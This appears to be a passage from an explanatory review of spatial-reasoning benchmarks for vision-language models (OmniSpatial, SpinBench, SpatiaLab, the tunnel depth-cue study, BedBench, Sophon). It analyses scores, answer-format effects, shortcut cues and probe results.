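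The overall score mixes spatial reasoning with other skills. For example, one traffic question asks whether the driver is keeping a safe distance on a highway, which requires knowing what distance is safe as well as judging the distance in the picture. Some localization tasks ask which icon to select on a screen.

Failure to find the objects explains only a small part of the gap. Jia and colleagues used a separate detector to locate the objects and added their positions to the question as text. This raised the overall scores of three models by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Much of the problem remained because positions in the picture don't show which way a tricycle faces.

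A training experiment also suggests that OmniSpatial requires more than the older template questions do. Training on 200,000 template questions raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, by 1.3 points, while training on OmniSpatial's 6,900 examples raised it by 7.8. The template questions did raise accuracy on questions from the camera's viewpoint, from 59.4% to 72.6%. Some of the larger gain may come from learning how OmniSpatial's annotators write questions, but adding the OmniSpatial examples to another model's training also raised its VSI-Bench score by two points.

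### When the viewpoint changes

OmniSpatial divides perspective taking into three parts, and the average hides a large difference between them:

| Viewpoint | People | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's | 98.5 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Another person's or object's | 94.3 | 48.4 | 39.5 |
| An imagined position | 90.3 | 48.2 | 39.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 score almost the same on questions asked from the camera's viewpoint. On questions that require another viewpoint, o3 scores about nine points higher but still answers fewer than half correctly.

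*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled benchmark designed to examine why this is hard. It has 2,739 questions about cars, faces, household objects and computer-generated tabletop scenes. The easier ones ask which picture shows a different car or which way an object moved. The hardest ask how a group of objects would look from the side or from behind. Every question states its frame of reference, so a model can't lose points for choosing a different but reasonable one, as it could on VSR. The benchmark leaves out height and vertical relations.

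Some questions show a person before and after a turn and ask which way the person turned. One version asks for the direction from the viewer's perspective and another from the person's own. The two answers are opposite when the person faces the camera, so a model that always answers from the viewer's perspective would get the second version wrong nearly every time, which is worse than guessing.

The published *SpinBench* study tested 43 models and found a strong bias towards the viewer's perspective. The project page reports that in an earlier round with 37 models, those that did best from the viewer's side did poorly from the other. People averaged 91.2% on the whole benchmark.

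Poor vision can't be the only cause, because many models also failed on a set of questions whose text describes the arrangement. For example, a model might be told that a clamp is in front of a marker, then asked which looks closer from behind. It only has to reverse the order and doesn't need the picture. Many models also gave contradictory answers when the researchers reworded a question without changing its logic. InternVL3-38B was consistent on 95.7% of such questions, while many other models were below 30%.

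### SpatiaLab's cluttered photographs

SpatiaLab has 1,400 questions in six categories, each with five task types. Wasi and colleagues collected images by crawling the web, searching for particular kinds of scene and taking their own photographs. The images contain an average of 21.5 objects, about 12 of them partly hidden, while a What'sUp photograph has two main objects.

Volunteer engineering graduates wrote the questions after training on each task type. They prepared every question in two forms, one with four answer options and one open-ended. Reviewers then checked that each question fitted its category, looked for ambiguity and confirmed the answers. About 1,400 of the original 1,500 questions remained.

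The table shows accuracies in per cent. The second column gives the highest score by any model in each category, so it combines the strengths of several models. The fourth column gives the score of GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 and the best model overall when no answer options were given.

| Category | Best model, options | People, options | GPT-5-mini, no options | People, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
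| Relative positioning | 66.0 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| Orientation | 60.4 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 70.3 |
| Depth and occlusion | 58.3 | 74.1 | 34.7 | 50.2 |
| Navigation | 56.5 | 87.8 | 37.1 | 62.9 |
| Size and scale | 55.2 | 88.9 | 42.5 | 65.5 |
| 3D geometry | 51.3 | 93.7 | 45.4 | 73.5 |
| All questions | 54.9 | 87.6 | 40.9 | 64.9 |

On multiple-choice questions, models come closest to people on depth and occlusion, but mainly because people do much worse there than in other categories. This category includes reflections, transparent surfaces and completely hidden objects. The largest gap, 42 points, is on 3D geometry, which includes questions about stability and whether one object fits inside another.

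Within relative positioning, InternVL3.5-72B came much closer to human level on questions about directions such as left, right, above and below. It scored 83.7% on these, compared with a human score of 91.5% for the whole category, but only 48.8% on questions about which object is nearest or farthest. The ability to judge directions, which older benchmarks test, seems to carry over fairly well to cluttered scenes. But these percentages match 36 and 21 correct answers out of 43, so each has a margin of error of more than ten points.

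### What the answer options add

Wasi and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy without answer options as about 10 to 25 points. Across 25 models, the drop averaged 23 points and ranged from 12 to nearly 32. People's accuracy also fell, by 22.6 points, so the drop alone does not show a weakness specific to models.

Some of it is simply the loss of lucky guesses. GPT-5-mini answered 54.29% of the questions correctly with options. Corrected for guessing among four options, that becomes

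(0.5429 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.39.

Its score without options was 0.41, so guessing could account for the entire drop. The next table makes the same comparison for other models and for people, in per cent:

| | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9 | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| o4-mini | 53.2 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.9 | 31.8 | 24.6 |
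| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| SpaceOm | 41.4 | 21.8 | 12.9 |
| People | 87.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |

For GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last two columns almost match. InternVL3.5-72B is level with GPT-5-mini when it has answer options but 17.6 points behind without them, so the answer format changes which model appears better. The options helped InternVL much more than random guessing would explain. It may have recognised answers that it couldn't produce, or ruled out implausible ones. SpaceOm, a small model trained specifically for spatial reasoning, shows a similar but smaller loss.

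A match between the two columns doesn't prove that a model guessed at random, because options can also mislead. On size and scale, o4-mini scored 40.9% with options and 44.0% without. Random guessing should have raised the first score, so some wrong options probably drew the model away from correct answers it would otherwise have given. These losses could cancel out what the model gains by ruling out other options.

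The two tests also differed in how much the models could write. With options, the models had to reply with a single number and could write at most ten tokens, while without options they wrote two to four sentences. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from having more room to reason or to add a mistake.

*OmniSpatial* shows that such instructions can change scores substantially even when the answer options stay the same. GPT-4.1-mini scored 39.2% when it had to reply with only a letter and 48.9% when it could write an analysis before a final answer line. Its letter-only score on pattern puzzles was 12.6%, well below chance, which suggests a problem with the reply format or its scoring as well as weak reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 44.0% when it replied with only a letter and lower under every other combination of prompt and scoring method. The same instructions can therefore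 favour one model over another.

Training on multiple-choice questions may not help a model answer without options. When Wasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40% of SpatiaLab and tested it on the rest, its score with options rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, but its score without them rose only from 34.4% to 35.5%. This suggests that the model mainly learned to choose among options. The evidence is weak, however, because the scores before training differ greatly from the same model's scores on the full benchmark, which were 41.4% with options and 12.9% without.

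SpatiaLab's open-answer scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash include percentages that are impossible with the stated numbers of questions, so they probably come from a smaller sample. The headings in the paper's table of score drops are also misaligned with the figures, and the column labelled "navigation" contains the overall drop. This probably explains the 0.99 correlation behind the paper's claim that navigation drives the overall drop.

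### Why people scored only 65%

Even after the correction for guessing, people scored 18.5 points lower without answer options. Their spatial ability is unlikely to have changed, so the drop must come from the help that options give, the wording of the questions or the grading.

Answer options often make clear what kind of answer is expected. *SpatiaLab* gives "What's to the left of the microwave?" as an example of a relative-positioning question. In a crowded kitchen, a jar, a kettle and a window might all be to its left. If only one of them is among the options, the question has one right answer. Without options, someone who names the kettle may be marked wrong because the reference answer is the jar. Asking how far a chair has turned without giving options creates a similar problem, because a person can't know how precise the answer has to be.

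Losses of this kind should occur in every category, and after the correction for guessing, people lost between 15 and 21 points in each of the six. If the main cause were one skill that people can use only when given answer options, the losses would probably vary more across categories.

Grading free-form answers is also less certain than checking a number. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. Wasi and colleagues had three people grade 240 of the same answers. The judge agreed with the majority on 88.0% of them overall, but only 81.0% for orientation and 71.4% for size and scale. Its errors could shift a score by several points if they mostly went in one direction, but would largely cancel out if they went equally in both. The human graders didn't always agree with each other either, so a better judge would not remove all the uncertainty.

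An error in the reference answer, by contrast, would lower scores in both formats. Such errors may partly explain why people scored only 74.1% on the multiple-choice depth and occlusion questions, although reflections and hidden objects are hard for people too.

GPT-5-mini scored 40.93% without options, but the other 59% of its answers were not necessarily spatial errors. Open answers prevent lucky guesses but add uncertainty about wording and grading. People scored 64.93% on the same questions, a gap of 24 points, compared with 33 points with options. The gap between models and people is large in both formats, so it is hard to attribute to lucky guesses alone or to wording and grading alone.

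### How current the scores are

The OmniSpatial results above come from models released by May 2025, and the SpatiaLab results from models released by about September 2025. SpatiaLab's main comparison includes GPT-5-mini but not the full GPT-5, so it may understate what the best models could do at the time. Neither set of results covers the much stronger models released in 2026.

Researchers still use the harder parts of these benchmarks. *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding* (October 2026) evaluates its method on OmniSpatial's 561 perspective-taking questions and on 509 SpinBench questions about objects or people that move or turn. Newer OmniSpatial scores can be compared with those from 2025 only if developers disclose whether they used its public training set. Training on the set's 6,900 examples raised a small model's score by nearly eight points.

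## Removing the image and reversing a depth cue

A model can score high on a spatial benchmark by using cues in the wording of the questions or in the pictures. Researchers can find the wording cues by removing the pictures, but to find a visual cue they need pictures in which it points to the wrong answer. Studies from 2026 have used both methods.

### Height as a substitute for depth

In most photographs, distant things appear higher in the frame than near ones. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use vertical position as a substitute for depth.

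The cue follows from geometry. Suppose a level camera with focal length f stands at height H above flat ground. A point on the ground at distance Z then appears below the horizon by

f × H / Z.

Doubling an object's distance halves its gap to the horizon, so the further of two chairs on the same floor appears higher. The rule fails when the objects don't share a floor. A lamp hanging close to the camera can appear well above a sofa at the far end of the room.

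Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two existing benchmarks by whether the rule gives the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench the further object is higher in 976 questions (80.9%) and lower in 129 (10.7%). In CV-Bench the figures are 363 (60.5%) and 65 (10.8%). In the remaining questions, the two objects differ in height by less than 5% of the picture.

A model that assumed the object higher in the image was further away, and guessed when the heights were similar, would score about 75% on CV-Bench's depth questions. On EmbSpatial-Bench, a model could miss every question that contradicts this rule and still score 89%.

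The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on questions where the height cue is right and questions where it is wrong. Chance is 25% on EmbSpatial-Bench's four-option questions and 50% on CV-Bench's comparisons of two objects.

| Model | EmbSpatial, cue right | EmbSpatial, cue wrong | CV-Bench, cue right | CV-Bench, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million extra examples | 60.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
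| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million extra examples | 60.9 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 95.4 |

Every model did worse when the depth cue was wrong. Extra training examples from five spatial datasets helped NVILA much more than Qwen2.5-VL. RoboRefer, a robotics model built on NVILA, was trained on over 20 million examples, some with depth measurements.

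The "cue wrong" group has only 65 CV-Bench questions, so scores near 50% have a margin of error of about 12 points. Photographs also mix height with other cues, such as apparent size and overlap, so the "cue wrong" questions may be harder for other reasons.

### A tunnel that separates the two cues

To vary height on its own, Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-drawn pictures of a straight corridor seen from one end. Each picture contains two objects attached to the floor, walls or ceiling. The researchers moved each object through 16 positions around the corridor, which changed where it appeared in the picture but not how far away it was.

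The 16 × 16 combinations, drawn 12 times each with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting, give 3,072 pictures. Each picture has four yes/no questions, which ask whether each object is closer or farther than the other, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | All pictures | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.3 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
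| Molmo-7B | 58.1 | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.2, default | 61.3 | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 95.3 | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 90.5 | 93.3 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 91.9 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.9 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million extra examples | 97.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers follow the height of the objects, although its overall score of 49.3% looks like guessing. The model is right about two thirds of the time when the height cue gives the correct answer, but about one third of the time when the cue is misleading.

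The last five models in the table lost little or no accuracy when the cue was wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate on those pictures. GPT-5.2 was 34 points less accurate without reasoning. SpatialTunnel scores for both models' successors are hard to find.

A small gap between the two conditions is a good sign only if the overall score is high. After training on 80,000 extra examples, Molmo scored exactly 50.0% in both, which is what a model would score if it always gave the same answer.

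More spatial training didn't steadily reduce the dependence on height. Molmo's gap between the two conditions was 28 points before extra training, 45 after 800,000 examples and 12 after two million. NVILA's rose from 9 points to 36 after 400,000 examples, then fell to 4 after two million. Qwen2.5-VL's gap shrank at first but ended at 35 points, wider than it started. If most of the training pictures follow the rule, as the benchmark photographs do, a model may learn this easy cue before it learns a more reliable one.

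Success in the tunnel doesn't fully carry over to photographs either. The trained version of NVILA scored highest in the tunnel but only 41.1% on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where the depth cue is wrong.

Apparent size is another cue that can mislead a model. Min and colleagues drew scenes in which the further object ranged from a third to three times the size of the nearer one. As the further object grew, the average probability assigned to the right answer fell from 0.89 to 0.64 for Molmo trained on two million extra examples and from 0.90 to 0.69 for NVILA with the same training, but only from 0.80 to 0.74 for RoboRefer. Before the extra training, Molmo and NVILA depended less on size but were much less accurate.

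### Measuring the confusion inside the model

The researchers also looked for the confusion in the models' activations. They asked about each picture twice, swapping the objects the second time, for example "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?" Because the picture is the same, subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves mostly the effect of reversing the relation. Averaging these differences over many pictures gives one vector for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close".

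The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The entanglement index combines four of these cosines:

E = ¼ × [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

In these models, "below" points almost exactly opposite to "above", and "close" almost exactly opposite to "far", so the index is roughly the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". A model that keeps height and distance separate should score near zero.

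The index was 0.54 for NVILA (an angle of about 57 degrees) and 0.55 after training on two million extra examples. RoboRefer's was 0.36 (about 69 degrees). But a low index doesn't guarantee good answers. Molmo without extra training had the lowest index in the comparison, 0.28, and still answered only 34.9% of the EmbSpatial-Bench questions correctly when the cue was wrong.

A second measure, distance coherence, predicted accuracy better. It is the average similarity of the far-versus-close differences from one picture to the next, so it is high if the model represents distance consistently. It was 0.05 for NVILA, 0.10 after two million extra examples and 0.18 for RoboRefer. Coherence measured in the tunnel correlated strongly with accuracy on the photographs where the cue is wrong (0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench). However, many of the models compared are versions of the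 same three, so there are fewer independent cases than models.

A model could have a positive entanglement index even if it registered both distance and height correctly and used only distance to answer. The researchers calculated the index from EmbSpatial-Bench pictures, where the further object is usually the higher one, and swapping two objects in a question about distance also reverses their order in height. The tunnel scores are firmer evidence that some models confuse distance with height.

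### Thirteen tasks without their pictures

BedBench (2026) uses computer-drawn objects made of 10 to 15 joined blocks, each shown from two opposite sides. Most of its thirteen tasks are about these objects:

- counting the blocks, in total or for each colour
- deciding whether the object fits into a given container, or has a column taller than a given height
- comparing two objects
- matching an object to its outlines from other directions.

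One further task uses scenes of boxes, cubes and cylinders.

Thirty volunteers averaged 70.0% over the thirteen tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 16 models, averaged 51.5%. The gap was widest on counting the blocks of each colour, where people scored 93.3% and no model exceeded 7.2%. Always giving the most common answer to each task would average 36.7%, so the best model scored only about 15 points above a strategy that ignores the images.

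The BedBench team then tested three open models on the questions without the images. The table gives accuracies in per cent with and without images, and the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Most common answer | Qwen3.5-27B, with / without | Gemma4-31B, with / without | GLM-4.6V-Flash, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks, no options | 34.0 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 35.0 / 0.0 | 22.2 / 34.0 |
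| Number of blocks, five options | 100.0 | 91.8 / 56.0 | 78.0 / 100.0 | 80.0 / 86.8 |
| Number of colours | 24.0 | 45.2 / 0.0 | 52.8 / 0.0 | 38.2 / 22.0 |
| Number of visible floors | 43.0 | 71.8 / 43.0 | 61.0 / 43.0 | 61.2 / 43.0 |
| Column above a given height? | 77.0 | 89.6 / 77.0 | 83.0 / 23.0 | 78.0 / 23.0 |
| Symmetrical outline? | 58.0 | 57.0 / 57.0 | 56.0 / 56.0 | 58.0 / 58.0 |

Without images, the models mostly repeated one answer. All three gave "3" as the number of floors for every object, which is right 43% of the time. GLM always gave "10" as the number of blocks, so it scored higher without the images than with them.

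The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses the image. On the column question, Gemma's score fell by 60 points without the image and Qwen's by 13. Most of that difference comes from their default answers, since Qwen defaulted to the common answer and scored 77%, while Gemma defaulted to the rare one and scored 23%. On the symmetry question, even with the images, no model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, so those scores are not evidence of visual reasoning.

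### A gain of 39 points from the order of the options

The five-option version of the block-counting task was designed to test the effect of answer format. The options ran from smallest to largest, and the correct number was always third. Across twelve open models, accuracy was on average 39.0 percentage points higher with these options than when the models had to give a number without options for the same pictures. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 39.8% to 91.8%.

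Random guessing can't explain a gain of this size. Corrected for guessing among five options, 91.8% becomes (0.918 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 90%, which is still 50 points above the score without options. But the correct answer is always the middle option, so a model can get every question right by choosing it without counting the blocks. Gemma favored the middle option when it had no images.

The result doesn't prove that the whole gain came from position. A model that can only estimate the number roughly might also do better when choosing from a short list. Shuffling the options would separate the two effects. BedBench does shuffle the candidates in its standard matching tasks, where always choosing the same position scores at most 37.3% with three candidates and 51.0% with two.

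### When text replaces the picture

An older result sounds similar but comes from a different kind of test. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, whose tasks include maps, mazes and grids of animal pictures. Each problem has a picture and a written description, and either alone is enough to answer it. For a grid, the description lists the animals row by row.

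Models given both a picture and a text description often scored higher when the picture was removed. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained about 20 points on the grids. Replacing the picture with random noise also helped several models, as did showing a picture of the wrong maze in the maze task.

Even without the image, the models had a description containing everything they needed to answer. The result suggests that the models of 2024 read a scene more reliably from text than from an image, and that the image could interfere. It doesn't mean that SpatialEval's questions can be answered without information about the scene.

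Training on images can improve how a model handles spatial text. Wang and colleagues found that most VLMs beat the language models they were built from when both received only text. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports the same for newer models on written scene descriptions, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%. A VLM's performance without an image may therefore come partly from the images used to train it.

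### Training a text-only model to find the leaks

Removing the image shows what a model can already answer without it, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* measures what a model could learn from them by training a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of the test questions and testing it on the rest. It does this five times, holding out a different fifth each time.

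The model is never tested on a question whose answer it has already seen, so any gain must come from patterns that the questions share. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, where the gains are large, these patterns are simple. In CV-Bench's depth questions, a book is the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention one, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention a bookcase. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, over half of the counting answers are "2". Questions about an object's size are easy to answer from its name, because dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size.

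An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 5.4 on MMStar.

The patterns matter because developers often train on questions made with the same templates. Training LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms raised its VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

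They then removed the 54% of the benchmark's questions that were easiest to answer from statistics about the answers. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with video from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The shorter version still contains some shortcuts and has a different mix of question types.

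In CV-Bench's depth questions, the names of the objects and how high they appear in the picture both hint at the answer. A text-only audit cannot detect the height cue.

### Is a reliable cue a shortcut?

One reply to these findings is that height is a real depth cue, which people use too. Among the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where the two objects clearly differ in height, the cue is right 976 times and wrong 129 times (about 7.6 to 1). A sensible observer should therefore go with height unless the other evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 7.6 to 1. That observer would also do worse when the cue is wrong, so lower accuracy on those questions is not by itself a sign of poor reasoning.

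This defence works better for the height cue than for the book cue in CV-Bench. The height cue follows from how cameras work and holds in any room with a floor. The book cue comes from one set of questions, in which a book is nearly always the closer object.

The tunnel results limit the defence, though. Height works as a depth cue on a floor because things further away appear higher, closer to the horizon. On a ceiling, the same geometry makes them appear lower. The corridor's edges are visible, so a model that applied the geometry correctly would reverse the rule for objects overhead. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Molmo-7B instead scored below 50% when the cue was wrong, so height outweighed everything else in the picture. The defence fits Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with reasoning much better, because they were right about nine times out of ten even when height was misleading.

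Those high scores could still come from another two-dimensional cue. In a straight corridor, an object on any surface appears closer to the middle of the picture the further away it is, so a model could use that rule without working out the scene in three dimensions. Qwen3-VL-235B's score on EmbSpatial-Bench's photographs still fell from 73.3% to 41.7% when height was a misleading depth cue.

Another reply is that a blind score above chance doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 53.8% without images and 58.8% with them, where chance was about 37%. The images may have affected more than 5% of the answers, because the models may have been right on different questions each time. For a single model with those two scores, the share of questions answered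 correctly both times could be anywhere from 12.6% to 53.8%.

The evidence supports this second reply. Gemma scored 100% on the five-option block count without images and 78% with them, so the images changed at least 22% of its answers from right to wrong. The tunnel results are stronger evidence. The tunnel questions have the same answers wherever the objects appear, so a model that ignored the picture would have scored the same when the height cue reversed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 34.2%.

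## Sophon: spatial questions with no objects or scenes

SpatialTunnel varies an object's height without changing its distance, but its pictures still show objects in a corridor. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses pictures with no objects or scene, only a grid and two sets of coloured dots, and asks how the two sets differ. Open models with about 7 billion parameters scored close to chance, yet a simple classifier could recover the direction of most shifts from those models' activations. A model can evidently encode spatial information that doesn't determine its answer.

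### A red copy of a blue pattern

A program places 30 to 60 blue dots at random, copies the pattern in red, and shifts, resizes or rotates the copy. (One group of items combines all three changes.) It works in three coordinate systems: a single line, ordinary x and y axes (Cartesian coordinates), and polar coordinates, which give each dot's distance from the centre and its angle. Rotations go up to 45 degrees either way, and the red pattern is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the size of the blue one. There are four types of question:

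- whether the two sets are aligned to within about one dot's width
- which way the red dots should move to match the blue ones, usually with two options
- which of two pictures shows the better alignment
- how large the rotation or the change of size is, as a number.

In a Cartesian item, the program might shift the red dots right by 0.12 of the axis, so that a blue dot at (0.30, 0.60) has a red counterpart at (0.42, 0.60). The model has to say whether the red dots should move left or right to match the blue ones. The answer is "left", the reverse of the shift. A model that always gave the direction of the shift would score near 0%, so that misunderstanding can't explain a score near 50%.

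With so many dots, the blue dot nearest a red one is usually not its counterpart, so pairing nearest dots doesn't work here. A model can instead compare the average positions of the red and blue dots, because the red average is also 0.12 further right. It can detect a change of size from how widely the dots spread. Rotating the pattern about its middle barely changes the average or the spread, which may be one reason rotation was the hardest change.

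### Three tiers of scores

The table shows each model's average percent accuracy on the Sophon questions with fixed answers, and its percent accuracy on the spatial part of BLINK, which has 143 questions about photographs.

| Model | Sophon | BLINK, spatial part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.7 | 81.1 |
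| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1 | 88.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.8 | 82.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.7 | 68.5 |

Thirty untrained people scored 84–94% on seven of the eight groups of questions and 71% on the eighth, which tests direction in polar coordinates. The order of the top two models is uncertain. GPT-5.4 averages about 85% and Gemini 82% across the 19 more detailed scores that Gazak and colleagues publish for each. Sophon scores for newer models are hard to find.

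Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have the same BLINK score but are 31.5 points apart on Sophon. Qwen also scored 93.6% on a test that the researchers call "What'sUp CLEVR". This test almost certainly uses What'sUp's tabletop photographs, not CLEVR's computer-drawn solids. It has about 410 items, close to the 412 photographs that Kamath and colleagues took for Subset B, and another version of their abstract calls the photographs they took themselves "RealCLEVR".

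On Sophon, the same Qwen model answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation. Grok 4.20 gave one answer at least 85% of the time in 17 of 23 groups of questions, and said "yes" to nearly every question about alignment. Gazak and colleagues made the models choose their words more randomly to check whether these fixed answers were hiding better ones. Qwen's fixed answers disappeared in nine of the ten groups that had them, but its accuracy rose by only two points on average.

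The researchers argue that models can solve existing spatial benchmarks by using object identity, typical scenes and common phrases, and Sophon removes these cues. This explanation fits What'sUp poorly, because it shows the same objects in every arrangement. Small models don't need a familiar scene either. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reported that the even smaller Qwen2-VL-2B judged left, right, above and below almost perfectly for drawn squares and other shapes. Sophon also differs from those tests because it uses overlapping sets of dots and asks for a movement instead of a position. Its low scores show that the skill doesn't carry over to this task, but they don't show that earlier high scores came from shortcuts.

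The contrast also varies by model. LLaVA-NeXT scored only 40.9% on the tabletop photographs, so its low Sophon score is less surprising.

### Detecting a rotation without its direction

The overall scores hide a weakness that the strongest models share with the small ones. These are accuracies in per cent on some of the two-option questions:

| Question | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
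|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right? | 87 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 49 |
| Up or down? | 85 | 93 | 86 | 82 | 53 |
| Rotation, Cartesian: aligned? | 85 | 93 | 93 | 56 | 52 |
| Rotation, Cartesian: which way? | 52 | 47 | 46 | 48 | 49 |
| Rotation, polar: which way? | 49 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 49 |

The leading models usually detected that a rotation had put the two sets out of line, but they did no better than guessing on which way to turn the red dots back. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose overall score puts it with the small models, named the direction of a shift along the x or y axis about as well as the leading models did. On shifts towards or away from the centre, it scored only 35%, well below all three leading models.

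Questions that ask for the size of a rotation need a different measure. If the true angles are spread evenly from 0 to 45 degrees, a model that always answers 22.5 is wrong by only 11.25 degrees on average. People's average errors were larger, at 24.1 degrees in Cartesian coordinates and 20.8 degrees in polar coordinates. Gazak and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between the answers and the true angles. In polar coordinates, it was 0.69 for people and 0.47 for GPT-5.4. With only 30 human answers, the plausible range for people runs from about 0.44 to 0.84, so they may not have done better than GPT-5.4. In Cartesian coordinates, the correlation was 0.20 for people and 0.37 for GPT-5.4.

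Claude Opus 4.6 did much better at estimating changes of size in polar coordinates, with a correlation of 0.86. Telling it that the factor lay between 0.70 and 1.30 lowered the correlation to 0.31, because it then tended to give a few standard values such as 0.85 and 0.95.

Opus's accuracy on shifts towards or away from the centre also fell, from 84.8% to 25.5%, when it had all six direction words to choose from instead of just "inward" and "outward". Some of this drop may come from the scoring program, which counts the last direction word in a reply as the answer.

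### What the probes recovered

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If h is the list of numbers at some point in the network, the probe computes

w · h + b

and outputs "left" if the result is positive and "right" if it is negative. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

Gazak and colleagues first trained probes on five image encoders. The probes identified the direction of the change in 83–85% of the pictures when they used activations from the best layer. They were right for 97–100% of shifts and size changes but only 57–78% of rotations, so the weakness on rotation seems to begin in the encoder.

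They then trained probes to distinguish left from right using the language model's activations at the point where it produces its answer. In four open models, these probes were 80–86% accurate at the last layer. When the models themselves had to choose between two opposite words, such as "left" and "right", they were correct 48–51% of the time.

A short calculation shows how both results can be true of the same activations. The model scores each word by comparing h with a vector u for that word. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it prefers "left" to "right" if

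h · (u_left − u_right) > 0.

The probe does much the same with its own vector, w. This vector was nearly perpendicular to u_left − u_right, at an angle of 81 to 88 degrees. The activations can therefore differ reliably between "left" and "right" pictures along w while carrying almost no information along u_left − u_right, the direction that decides the model's answer. But a small overlap is enough if it is consistent, so the angle alone doesn't explain the failure. The angle stayed in the same range in models that answered almost perfectly after further training.

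A probe can also fail to detect information that the model uses. On BLINK, probes of the image encoders scored 48–62%, while the complete models scored 69–89%. Gazak and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer BLINK's questions partly from knowledge about objects. A simpler explanation is that the encoder never receives the question, so a probe of its output has no information about whether the question concerns the car and the cat or two other things.

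The researchers also tested whether the language model could answer when given the dots' coordinates as text. On the single line, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 47% to 89% for alignment and from 41% to 85% for direction. However, the text version is easier than the picture in one respect, because it lists each set's dots in order of their first coordinate. A shift along a line doesn't change that order, so the first numbers in the two lists belong to the same dot, and comparing them gives the answer. The result shows that the model can make the final comparison, but not that it could match the two patterns.

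### What fine-tuning changed

Gazak and colleagues trained four open models on Sophon with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a network and keeps its original weights fixed. In one version of the test, training on 1,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 54.7% to 80.2%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 89.2%.

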